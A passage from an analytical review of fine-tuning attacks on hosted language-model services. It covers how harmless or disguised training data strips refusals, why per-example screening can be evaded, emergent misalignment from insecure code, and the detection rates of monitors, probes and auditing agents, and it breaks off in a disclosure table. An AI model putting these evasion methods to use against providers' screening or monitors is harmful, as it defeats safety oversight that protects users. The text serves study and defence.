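Here a_t is the token at position t and a_{<t} stands for the tokens before it. A model that normally refuses harmful requests assigns a very low probability to the opening of a training answer that complies with one, so the first terms of the sum are large and have the largest effect on the weights. When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on 100 openly harmful examples, its first few words did change most, and its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

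This reasoning does not apply directly to harmless data, because the model already starts its answers to harmless requests helpfully before fine-tuning. More direct evidence comes from Kazdan and colleagues, who fine-tuned three open-weight models on HelpSteer, a public dataset of ordinary requests and answers. They then had the original model write the first 15 tokens of each answer and the fine-tuned model write the rest. Most of the harmful answers had depended on how the fine-tuned model began, as the harmfulness rate fell from 47% to 14% for Llama 3 8B, from 34% to 12% for Gemma 2 9B and from 60% to 19% for Mistral 7B.

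Cao and colleagues' probe also points to the start of the answer. Just before the answer begins, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% for the other models. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation remained. This is a correlation, and a probe measures what information a model's activity contains, which may differ from what the model uses. Still, the probe and the 15-token experiment together make a loss of refusal at the start of the answer the better-supported explanation, at least for open-weight models. Nobody outside OpenAI can run either test on GPT-4, because both require access to the model's internals or control over how it generates each answer.

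### GPT-4o in 2025

Kazdan and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 HelpSteer examples through OpenAI's service, as a control for their experiments with disguised data. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 4.3% of their 300 test requests (about 13), compared with 8.6% (about 26) for untuned GPT-4o. Ordinary fine-tuning had not made the model more harmful and may have made it slightly safer.

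One possible reason is that OpenAI moderates fine-tuned models more strictly, as the researchers suspected. One of the sample answers they published, from another GPT-4o model they had fine-tuned, breaks off with the words "Content moderated", apparently because of an output filter. Filters can hide much of a model's loss of safety. When Kazdan and colleagues applied Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to the answers of the three open-weight models trained on HelpSteer, the rates fell to between 13% and 25%.

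But the result could also have occurred without any new safeguard. Fine-tuning on Alpaca had hardly changed GPT-4 in 2023, so it would be unsurprising if one ordinary dataset left GPT-4o unharmed two years later. GPT-4o may have had more durable safety training, or OpenAI may have added refusal examples during fine-tuning. The open-weight models had also trained on more data, up to 5,000 examples. The wording of the test matters too. Kazdan and colleagues do not describe adding encouraging text to the test requests, and Pelrine and colleagues' last model would have looked almost as safe on plain requests.

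A customer cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model's original training or from something OpenAI added later, because both look the same. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on Pelrine and colleagues' 100 examples would at least have ruled out the choice of data as the reason the results differed, but Kazdan and colleagues built all their harmless files from HelpSteer.

Other recent measurements show that newer open-weight models can still lose safety in this way. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Dolly substantially increased the harmfulness of Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models. The increase was smaller when the researchers had first removed selected weights from the models. A provider could make a similar change before any customer uploads data, but these experiments don't show whether any provider has.

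### What a post-training safety test would catch

Screening could in principle look for harmless examples that weaken safety, and DataShield attempts this. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI describes such a check in its customer guide, so their main chance to notice accidental damage before a customer uses the model is the test after training. This test measures the model's behaviour directly, so it doesn't depend on whether the training data looked harmful. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

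In its Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft tests fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 by simulating conversations with them, as it does with the standard models. The tests cover the same four categories as its data screening: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Microsoft does not charge customers for training a model that exceeds the acceptable rate of harmful answers.

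Such a test would probably catch a broad loss of refusals like the one Pelrine and colleagues produced with 100 safe answers. It could more easily miss the uneven damage that Qi and colleagues found, because Microsoft's four categories don't include malware, economic harm, fraud or political campaigning. OpenAI's 13 categories include advice on illicit acts, which should cover at least some fraud. A test that used only plain requests would also give a good result for the model with rates of 3.5% and 80.8%. Microsoft does not specify in its description how hard the simulated user presses or what rate it considers acceptable.

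A customer whose harmless data fails the test may also have trouble fixing the problem. Microsoft's sample error message advises the customer to review the training data and resubmit the job, but there may be no harmful example to remove. OpenAI's guide is more useful because it suggests looking for areas where the customer could add training data. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, the customer whose earlier dataset no longer passed had trained only on questions about data analysis and plans for answering them. The customer asked whether something had changed at OpenAI.

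## What did disguised data show about the limits of screening?

Disguised data is meant to weaken a model's refusals, which harmless data can also do by accident. In 2024 and 2025, four research teams submitted disguised data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Each time, OpenAI trained a model on the data and let the researchers use the model.

### What OpenAI accepted

Halawi and colleagues disguised their harmful dataset so that every example looked innocuous, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 on it. A later paper on defences, *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), puts the success rate of one version of this attack at 99.4%.

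In *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues report that OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmful data the team had disguised. GPT-4o refused 94% of the team's forbidden requests before fine-tuning and about 4% afterwards. According to the team's full paper, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), one researcher came up with the method in a morning and carried it out in an afternoon.

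The same team also tried a weaker disguise on four of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's checks stopped the attack on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 still learned a moderate amount of harmful behaviour. Pelrine and colleagues had found GPT-4 better protected than GPT-3.5 in December 2023, but less than a year later it was one of the less protected of the four.

Kazdan and colleagues got disguised data accepted for fine-tuning two models, and report attack success rates of 57% for GPT-4o and 72% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 8.6% of their requests. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) used data made up of ordinary-looking examples, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on it. Most of that team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

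These success rates come from different tests, so they don't show which disguise worked best. They also don't show how long each weakness lasted. The closest thing to a broad retest is *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), which re-created eight published attacks through OpenAI's service to produce harmful models for testing a detector. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on new versions of the data from Halawi and colleagues and from Kazdan and colleagues. OpenAI was therefore still accepting the kind of disguise that Halawi and colleagues had published more than a year earlier, and for a newer model.

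Egler and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on one of Qi and colleagues' 2023 datasets, which contained no openly harmful text. Murphy and colleagues had reported that the 2023 attacks no longer worked against current systems. Both reports can be true if OpenAI's checks remained looser for its oldest model. Because the researchers included only attacks that had worked, the eight attacks show that OpenAI accepted these datasets but can't be used to estimate what share of disguised datasets it would accept.

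OpenAI's public Moderation API flagged nothing in most of the eight datasets. In the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, another customer found that OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning files could be stricter than this public tool, but that screening also accepted the disguised data.

### Why checking one example at a time is not enough

Halawi and colleagues expected a contest in which providers improve their classifiers and attackers respond with new disguises. Davies and colleagues argue that a provider can't win this contest as long as it relies on "pointwise" checks, which judge each example or exchange separately.

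A simple pointwise check on a file of n examples has this form:

$$\text{reject the file if}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} c(z_i) > k$$

Here c(z) is 1 if the classifier flags example z and 0 if it does not, and k is the number of flagged examples the provider tolerates. Davies and colleagues think OpenAI's screening works this way, because its rejection message refers to "too many examples" that violate its policies. The sum does not depend on how the examples relate to one another. If the harm lies in a pattern across the file, and a legitimate customer could have uploaded any one of the examples, the classifier can catch the file only by flagging examples that would be acceptable in other files.

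The argument needs a definition of an acceptable example. Davies and colleagues require that both the user and the model keep to the provider's policies, and that the model would have been reasonably likely to give the same answer before fine-tuning. They then make two assumptions:

- The provider allows some requests that contain harmful text, as long as the request itself is legitimate. OpenAI's published rules for its models, for example, allowed requests to translate, summarise or classify such text.
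- The model's answers vary in ways that look normal and recur across many questions. This is usually true of language models, because they choose their words partly at random.

Under these assumptions, many individually acceptable exchanges can together convey harmful information. A provider could make the first assumption false by banning all harmful text, but this would shut out customers such as those training content moderation models, and it might not help much. When Davies and colleagues removed all harmful text from the training data and kept it only in the test requests, GPT-4o still answered 69% to 98% of the forbidden questions correctly, depending on the topic and the version of the data.

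In the main experiments, GPT-4o got at least 98% of the multiple-choice questions right. The questions covered two forbidden topics, explosive devices and copyright theft, and had not appeared in the model's training. But the researchers had kept only questions on which several leading models agreed, so GPT-4o probably knew most of the answers already. The high scores show that fine-tuning had made this knowledge available without making the model noticeably less capable.

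The reliance on multiple-choice questions is also the main limitation of the result. Choosing one of four options conveys at most two bits of information, far less than written instructions do. The researchers outlined how the attack might produce longer answers but did not test this, and they thought doing so might make the model less capable. They did not consider their attack the most practical one and said it did not increase short-term risk.

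The argument also applies only to checks that examine each example separately. A check that compared examples across a whole file, or a customer's requests over several weeks, might find the pattern. Davies and colleagues explored this only briefly. They made the pattern harder to find in small groups of examples, and GPT-4o mini still learned it, but they did not build a detector to test against it. The paper's conclusion is about one class of defence, and a monitor in its experiments stopped most of the older attacks. The summary on the institute's website goes further, describing current defences against fine-tuning misuse as ineffective.

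### Insecure code

Some training data is harmful even though nobody disguised it or intended an attack. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws. They did this to study what a model learns from a narrow task, not to defeat OpenAI's checks. The fine-tuned model gave what a follow-up study from OpenAI called "stereotypically malicious responses" to unrelated requests (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

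Code with a security flaw does not look like hate speech or instructions for violence, and there are legitimate reasons to train a model on it, such as teaching it to find flaws. None of the 13 categories in OpenAI's post-training test mentions insecure code. OpenAI's screening did not necessarily malfunction when it accepted the data. It checked for content that broke OpenAI's policies, and this data caused harm without containing any obvious example of such content.

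This is a different weakness from the one Davies and colleagues describe. A security expert reading the examples one at a time could have spotted the flaws, as could a classifier built for the purpose. But rejecting all insecure code would have been too crude, because the effect depended on how the code was presented. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had the same effect.

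Data on other subjects would be even harder to screen. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on incorrect advice about car maintenance, its suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank. Training on incorrect answers in many other narrow subjects also led to broadly unethical behaviour, while training on correct answers did not. To screen for this, a provider would have to check whether the answers in its customers' training data were correct.

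The same research suggests that a provider might do better to examine the model after training. OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that became stronger in the misaligned models, and reducing it made them behave better. Further training on just 120 examples of secure code cut the rate of misaligned answers to 0% in a model trained on insecure code. OpenAI proposed using such patterns as an early warning during training, but did not say it had applied this to customers' jobs. In work published that October, Egler and colleagues had again used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o on Betley and colleagues' insecure code.

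### What better monitoring caught

Disguised data often looks strange even when nobody can tell that it is harmful. Halawi and colleagues used a model to judge exchanges with their fine-tuned GPT-4, and it rated 91.1% of the disguised ones "unclear" instead of good. A provider willing to block exchanges just for looking strange could therefore have stopped many of them.

Davies and colleagues tested this idea with two monitors, both made by giving instructions to o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. One looked for exchanges that broke OpenAI's rules, and the other looked for exchanges that seemed unusual or might be an attempt to get around a safeguard. Both judged one exchange at a time. The researchers adjusted the instructions using public sets of requests and openly harmful exchanges, but not the disguised data. They then tried the monitors on their own two attacks and on two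 methods from Halawi and colleagues' study.

| Attack on GPT-4o | Topic | Correct answers, no added monitor | Correct answers, both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues, method A | Explosives | 62.3% | 16.4% |
| Halawi and colleagues, method A | Copyright | 100.0% | 28.2% |
| Halawi and colleagues, method B | Explosives | 90.2% | 34.4% |
| Halawi and colleagues, method B | Copyright | 94.9% | 23.1% |
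| Davies and colleagues, method A | Explosives | 98.4% | 96.7% |
| Davies and colleagues, method A | Copyright | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Davies and colleagues, method B | Explosives | 98.4% | 82.0% |
| Davies and colleagues, method B | Copyright | 100.0% | 87.2% |

Together, the two monitors blocked 65.6% to 76.9% of the test cases from the 2024 methods. The monitor for rule-breaking had caught only 12.8% to 32.8% on its own, so most of the benefit came from looking for suspicious exchanges. OpenAI's own screening also flagged the questions about explosives in one of the re-created datasets, and the researchers had to train without them.

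A more capable monitor than o1-mini would probably have done better, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, could work out what the disguised exchanges from the 2024 methods meant and recognise them as harmful. This kind of disguise becomes less useful as monitors improve. Davies and colleagues' own data contained much less for the monitors to find, and the researchers attributed the few blocked cases to mistakes by the monitors.

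A provider, unlike its customers, can also look inside the model. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* tested a probe, the kind of classifier that Cao and colleagues used, on fine-tuned versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B. The probe detected 96.8% to 100% of harmful material under seven kinds of disguise, three of which were not in its training data, and correctly classified at least 99.6% of ordinary material. OpenAI's Moderation API detected at most 0.2% of the disguised harmful material.

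When trained only on plain text, the probe had limited success with unfamiliar disguises, but adding one family of disguises to its training improved it dramatically. The researchers did not test it against attackers who knew about the probe and tried to evade it, or against the kind of data that Davies and colleagues used. Like their monitors, the probe evaluates one request at a time. But it uses the activity of the fine-tuned model, which may contain traces of the training that are invisible in the text, so one can't tell from their argument whether the probe would fail.

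*CANARY* (2026) proposes a related method that would not require examples of known attacks. A provider would run unlabelled prompts through the model, without generating answers, and check the model's internal activity for signs of harmful training. The provider could do this before giving the customer access.

### Auditing agents

Egler and colleagues tried to combine the evidence that separate checks miss. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 tools to investigate a fine-tuning job before the customer could use the resulting model. Claude could read the training examples, have another model summarise the whole file, and ask the customer's model the same questions before and after fine-tuning. It could also write code and run Qi and colleagues' 330 forbidden requests, either unchanged or adapted to what it had noticed in the training data. It ended each audit by giving the job a risk score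 from 0 to 10.

Many of the harmful models behaved well on standard requests and gave harmful answers only when asked in the way their training data had prepared them for. A post-training safety test that uses the same requests for every customer can miss this. An auditor that has read the training file and can adapt its requests may work out what to ask.

The researchers tested the auditor with several sets of tools. With each set, it audited eight harmful and five harmless fine-tuned models 20 times each, for 260 audits per set and more than 1,400 in total. The table shows in how many audits the auditor detected a harmful model at each false alarm rate the researchers allowed.

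| What the auditor could do | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the standard forbidden requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read examples and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Use all the tools, with adapted requests | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Read examples, question both models and review ten earlier audits | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

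With all its tools, the auditor detected 56.2% of the harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, nearly three times as many as with the standard requests alone. It caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time, including the two based on Halawi and colleagues' work. Most of these datasets contained nothing that the Moderation API would flag.

The 56.2% detection rate is fragile, though. Only 100 of the 260 audits with this set of tools were of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate amounts to one false alarm. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm, detection fell to 6.2%. The harmless audits also covered only five datasets, with much less variety than the data real customers upload. Having another auditor review ten earlier audits looks more dependable, because it detected almost half of the harmful cases without any false alarms.

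Some of the false alarms were reasonable because ordinary fine-tuning had slightly weakened the model's safeguards. For example, a harmless model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. Others were mistakes, as when the auditor gave high risk scores to a model trained on a dataset about proteins and disease because it mistook the data for false medical information. A detector built to find bad intentions can't settle whether to block customers whose models became less safe by accident, so the provider would have to decide.

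Cost is a smaller obstacle. An audit limited to reading examples and questioning the models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the researchers' fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average. Using more tools or repeating the audit ten times would cost more.

Egler and colleagues expected attackers to adapt, for example by writing training data that misleads the auditor. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they thought a more skilled attacker might succeed. Their eight attacks did not include the one by Davies and colleagues. An auditor that sees the whole file and can question the finished model could in principle find the kind of pattern that attack uses, because it doesn't have to judge examples one at a time. Nobody has shown that it does.

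## Which safeguards can outsiders infer, and how surely?

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* tested the researchers' own auditing agent, so they could read why it had judged a job risky. Outsiders cannot do that with a provider's checks. A customer sees only whether the service refuses the job, withholds the finished model, blocks an answer or restricts the account. Each of these outcomes suggests a particular safeguard but can have other causes.

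### What each outcome implies

Restrictions on access are the easiest to observe, because companies announce them, but it is harder to tell whether safety is the reason. When Halawi and colleagues published their attack in 2024, OpenAI let only trusted commercial partners fine-tune GPT-4. That fits a safety motive, but companies often release unfinished products to a few partners first. The motive for OpenAI's 2026 wind-down of fine-tuning is also unclear. A customer who quoted the company's notice in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money, but the quoted passage gives no reason.

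When a service refuses a job, the error message usually shows whether data screening was responsible. Microsoft's messages, for example, list the types of harm it found. Cohen (2024) posted one in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI). Microsoft had rejected a GPT-4o fine-tuning file for violence that OpenAI's public Moderation API had not flagged. The message is good evidence that Microsoft screened the file, but it doesn't show that the file contained anything violent.

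OpenAI names no category in its rejection message, so researchers have to guess why their data was rejected. Davies and colleagues could only suspect that particular words had led OpenAI to flag one of their datasets. A job can also fail for reasons unrelated to its content. OpenAI's *Elevated rates of job failures for gpt-3.5-turbo fine tuning jobs* (2023) records a fault on 12 September of that year, about a month before Qi and colleagues published their attack on the same model. Anyone who counted failed jobs that evening without reading the error messages would have overestimated how many the screening had blocked.

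Safeguards may also depend on the customer's account. In the forum thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, someone who appears to work at OpenAI mentions a "trust tier" in which the company reviews its partners' use cases. If trusted partners face different checks, results from researchers with special access may not apply to ordinary customers.

If a model finishes training but the customer can't use it, the likely cause is a post-training safety test. OpenAI tells customers which categories a model failed, which makes this inference fairly safe. A failure is weaker evidence about the data. In the May 2026 thread *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a customer complained that OpenAI had flagged a fine-tuning run for harassment, although the data concerned a specialised programming language and contained "ZERO" harassment. This may have been a false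 positive, as the customer claimed. But a post-training test is run on the model's answers, so harmless data can cause a real failure by weakening the model's refusals. A model can also fail because the test itself broke down.

When a provider releases a harmful model, what outsiders can infer about its safeguards depends on how easily a test would detect the harm. The models that Qi and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues trained in late 2023 fulfilled most forbidden requests, so even a simple test should have caught them. OpenAI therefore either ran no post-training test on these models or did not use it to block them. But Halawi and colleagues' GPT-4 model refused every forbidden request written in plain English. It would have passed an ordinary safety test, so its release is no evidence that OpenAI lacked one.

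If the service says it has blocked an answer, that suggests an output filter. A refusal without such a notice may come from the model's original training. In Kazdan and colleagues' tests, a moderation notice cut off one GPT-4o answer, which is direct evidence of a filter. They also suspected that OpenAI filtered fine-tuned models more strictly than standard ones, but this has less support because it rests on low harmfulness rates that could have other causes.

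Outsiders may not even be able to tell at which stage a filter operates. The "certain input prompts" that OpenAI filtered after hearing from Zhan and colleagues could be prompts in the training file or requests sent to the fine-tuned model. The second is more likely, because their training examples still passed.

Outsiders know least about account enforcement. OpenAI warns that repeated policy violations can lead to a whole organisation losing access, and Kazdan et al. cite a similar warning about repeated suspicious activity. The attack studies are a poor test of whether OpenAI acts on these warnings, because Zhan et al. and Halawi et al. worked with the company's permission and it had no reason to suspend them. A researcher who lost an account might also not learn whether the training file, the later requests or something else was the cause.

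The table sets out what this evidence supports for each safeguard. Dates are those of publication where the date of the test is unknown.

| Safeguard | Provider | Date | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | OpenAI | 2026 | Announced closure to new customers | Certain, but the motive is unknown |
| Data screening for GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | October 2023 | Accepted 100 openly harmful examples | Strong evidence of a gap |
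| Data screening for GPT-4 | OpenAI | December 2023 | Rejected files it accepted for GPT-3.5 (Pelrine and colleagues) | Strong evidence that it worked on these files |
| Data screening | Microsoft | October 2024 | Rejection message naming violence (Cohen) | Strong evidence that it existed, none on how much harmful data it caught |
| Data screening | Amazon | July 2025 | Flagged a harmless dataset (Murphy and colleagues) | Good evidence that it existed, weak on accuracy |
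| Data screening | Google, Vertex AI | July 2025 | Accepted entirely harmful files (Murphy and colleagues) | Strong evidence of a gap |
| Post-training test | OpenAI | Late 2023 | Released openly harmful models | Strong evidence that no effective test applied to them |
| Post-training test | OpenAI | 2025–2026 | Published description and customers' failed models | Strong evidence that it exists, weak on what it catches |
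| Post-training test | Microsoft | 2024–2026 | Published description | The company's word only |
| Output filter for fine-tuned models | OpenAI | 2025 | One interrupted answer and low harmfulness rates | Good evidence that it existed, weak evidence that it was stricter |
| Account enforcement | OpenAI | 2026 | Published warning | The company's word only |

Results from one service may not apply to the same provider's other services. Murphy and colleagues tested Google's models through Vertex AI and noted that the Gemini API, another Google service, had substantially different safety behaviour. The entry for Google therefore applies only to Vertex AI.

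### One flagged example or too many?

Published accounts disagree about how many flagged examples make OpenAI reject a fine-tuning job. Li, Wang and Li (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings*, agree with Halawi and colleagues that one is enough, and call this a "zero-tolerance" policy. Kazdan and colleagues write that OpenAI rejects files with too many violations but gives no exact number. To define a realistic attacker for their experiments, they assumed that training could not proceed if more than 15% of the examples were blocked.

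OpenAI's own documents don't give the threshold at which its screening rejects a training file. OpenAI gave none when it announced the screening in August 2023. Davies and colleagues report that by 2025 its documentation used the phrase "too many examples", which also appears in the rejection message in the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. The safety section of the 2026 guide describes only the test after training, and mentions pass thresholds without giving figures.

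The rejection message gives a second possible reason, that the file "attempts to create model outputs that violate OpenAI's usage policies". That reason doesn't depend on a count. OpenAI could tolerate a few borderline examples but reject a file that has many of them or a single blatant one, and customers would get the same message either way. Both accounts could then be partly right.

The experiments fit a tolerance above zero better than a tolerance of zero. OpenAI had said it used its Moderation API for screening. When Qi and colleagues ran that API on their own file, it flagged about a fifth of the answers, yet OpenAI accepted the file in October 2023. If OpenAI was using the API with the usual settings, a single flagged example can't have been enough to reject a file. The file would also have failed the 15% limit that Kazdan and colleagues assumed for 2025.

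Murphy and colleagues' results point the same way for newer models. OpenAI accepted files in which 100 openly harmful examples made up a small share of the data. Suppose that a classifier catches each harmful example with probability s, independently of the others. The chance that it misses all h harmful examples in a file is then

$$P(\text{no flags})=(1-s)^h$$

If s, the chance that the classifier flags a given harmful example, is 20%, roughly the Moderation API's rate on Qi and colleagues' data, then the chance of missing all 100 is about two in ten billion. A rule that rejected any file with a flagged example would almost certainly have stopped the attack. This argument fails if OpenAI checked only a sample of each file, or if the classifier missed the examples for a shared reason.

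The evidence from Kazdan and colleagues is weaker than it looks. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their data even though the public Moderation API flagged about 10% of it, but the screening may have used a different classifier that flagged none of it. Forum reports suggest that the two do differ. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer writes that the Moderation API flagged nothing in a dataset, even at a threshold of 0.001, yet OpenAI rejected the dataset for all the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models and accepted it for GPT-3.5. The share of examples that the Moderation API flags therefore doesn't reliably predict whether OpenAI will accept a dataset, and the limit may differ between models.

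The obvious test would be to upload a file with exactly one example that OpenAI was sure to flag, but neither Halawi and colleagues nor Li and colleagues describe doing this. Halawi and colleagues' account may still have been correct for the restricted GPT-4 programme they used. Li and colleagues also use which of their files passed to guess which model does the screening, though they couldn't see the system. OpenAI probably tolerated some flagged examples for most of the period, but outsiders don't know the limit.

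### One model and 59 requests

Many of the studies report precise-looking harmfulness rates, but the precision often concerns something other than the safeguard. Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 56 of 59 requests, or 94.9%. A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

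Here p̂ is the observed share (56/59), n is the number of requests (59) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 86% to 98%. This range accounts for the uncertainty from testing only 59 requests of this kind, but not for how the results might change if GPT-4 were fine-tuned again on the same file with a different random seed, because all 59 answers came from one trained model.

If a team trains J models and puts m requests to each, the variance of the average harmfulness rate is roughly

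$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{request}}^2}{Jm}$$

The first term reflects differences between training runs, and the second reflects differences between requests. Testing a single model with more requests reduces only the second term. Kazdan and colleagues report a 57% success rate on GPT-4o with a margin of 2.9 percentage points, which is the standard error expected from 300 requests to a single model. Murphy and colleagues grouped results by test request when calculating their confidence intervals, which accounts for some requests being easier than others but not for differences between training runs.

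Cao and colleagues found that changing the random seed typically shifted the rates of their open-weight models by about five points. A shift of that size could explain why Kazdan and colleagues' GPT-4o had a rate of 4.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 8.6% before, but not a rise from 6.8% to 94.9%. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models to find out whether safety measurements were repeatable. Its authors had run into this kind of variation when they wanted to compare ways of keeping models safe.

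Li and colleagues report results for four OpenAI models over five independent runs each. Attack success rates were all above 95%, with standard deviations of at most 0.6 points. When an attack works almost every time, its success rate can vary little between runs, so a single trained model may be representative. Success rates in the middle of the range need more runs.

Evidence about data screening depends on the number of fine-tuning jobs submitted, not the number of test requests, because the service makes one screening decision per job. Zhan and colleagues got all 56 harmful answers after OpenAI accepted one file, and asking the model another thousand questions would add no evidence about how often OpenAI rejects such files.

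Suppose a team uploads n different files of the same kind and the service accepts them all. If the true rejection rate is q, the probability of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rejection rate still compatible with it, at 95% confidence, is

$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

Ten accepted uploads in ten attempts are therefore consistent with a true rejection rate of up to 26%, and a single accepted upload with a rate of up to 95%. To bring the limit below 5%, a team would need 59 accepted uploads in a row. Murphy and colleagues paid about $50 per job on average for closed models, so 59 jobs would cost roughly $3,000, and each would take 1.5 to 4 hours.

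The calculation assumes that the uploads are independent, which is hard to achieve. Submitting the same file ten times mainly tests whether the screening is consistent. The files also need to be a fair sample of some defined kind of data, but attack researchers usually revise their data until something gets through. Li and colleagues' early files failed and the later ones passed, so the acceptances show that a determined customer could succeed, but they can't be used to estimate how often OpenAI caught such data.

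### Why one success proves more than one block

Small samples are less of a problem for showing that a gap exists, because one case is enough. If a provider accepts a harmful file and releases a model that is clearly more harmful than before, its safeguards had a gap on that date, for that model and type of account. No number of blocked uploads can show that the safeguards work, because some other file might still get through. Murphy and colleagues describe the same imbalance for attackers, who need only one method that works, while the provider must stop every method.

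In experiments in December 2023, Pelrine and colleagues found that OpenAI rejected their openly harmful files for GPT-4 but accepted training data that included biased answers about a public figure. They then got GPT-4 to produce targeted misinformation about that person. Testing only the openly harmful files could have led them to overestimate how well GPT-4 fine-tuning was protected, because the rejection was very little evidence about how OpenAI would treat data like the biased answers.

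A block may not even show that the provider recognised the harmful content. Amazon's screening flagged an ordinary dataset that OpenAI had accepted, so Murphy and colleagues had to replace it. If a service also rejects many harmless files, its rejection of a harmful one is unremarkable. The useful quantity is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{rejected}\mid\text{harmful file})}{P(\text{rejected}\mid\text{similar harmless file})}$$

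A ratio near one means that the screening barely distinguishes harmful files from harmless ones. Researchers can estimate the ratio only if they also upload harmless files that resemble the harmful ones in length, subject and format. In the thread about image fine-tuning, the person who appears to work at OpenAI acknowledged the difficulty of telling the two apart, wishing for "better precision around which datasets were harmful vs not".

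Some rejections are much more informative because they can be compared with an acceptance. OpenAI accepted Pelrine and colleagues' openly harmful files for GPT-3.5 but rejected them for GPT-4, which rules out a badly formatted file as the cause. Published successes can't show how common gaps in the safeguards are, because a team whose uploads all fail has less to publish.

### Services that change without notice

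Any of these conclusions can become outdated without an announcement. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer's earlier dataset no longer passed, and the reply advised waiting "a day or two" before retrying a rejected job. A researcher who resubmits a file within minutes may just see the same problem again, and should not count the second failure as new evidence.

OpenAI says its enforcement criteria may change as it observes real-world use or releases new models. Frequent changes can be good for security, and a company has reasons not to tell attackers what it has altered, but outsiders are left with isolated observations. Two dated tests of the same file, as with Zhan and colleagues' dataset, can show that a change happened between them, but not what caused it or whether it lasted. The upload dates matter more than the publication date, which can be months later. Halawi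 and colleagues, for example, gave OpenAI more than 90 days' notice before releasing their results.

### Would deeper access help?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than "black-box" access, which only lets them send requests and read answers. "White-box" access to a model's weights and internal activity allows stronger attacks and a closer look at how the model works. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as code, documentation, data and methods.

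The attack studies fall between these categories. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning among the benefits of white-box access, but customers of a hosted service can fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. This "gray-box" access, as Pelrine and colleagues call it, was enough to expose serious gaps. But most of the open questions about screening are about thresholds, logs and dates of changes, and outside-the-box access would answer these more directly than the weights would. Without handing over the model, a provider could show an auditor which check stopped a job, how many examples it flagged, and how often it rejected legitimate customers.

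Some practitioners consider black-box audits adequate. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), the blogger mathbabe, a commercial auditor, describes reading the paper hoping to learn what deeper access would add, and being "not very impressed". The post attributes the paper's view to academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia.

Auditors also have good reason not to rely on privileged access alone, because outside tests examine what customers actually get. An auditor who had only read OpenAI's August 2023 announcement might have recorded its screening as a working safeguard. With the company's logs, an auditor could have learned why the screening flagged none of Qi and colleagues' examples, but someone had to upload the examples to discover the failure.

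## How were providers told, and what did they do?

Researchers who find a flaw in a commercial product usually tell the company privately and give it time to act before they publish. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, comes from software security. Five of the teams that attacked fine-tuning services report some version of it, though only Kazdan and colleagues give exact dates.

The table shows what each team reported. "None mentioned" means the researchers do not describe any notice in their main text or acknowledgements, though they may have given one.

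| Study | Company told | When and how | Documented response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI | Before publication | Discussions, but no specific change |
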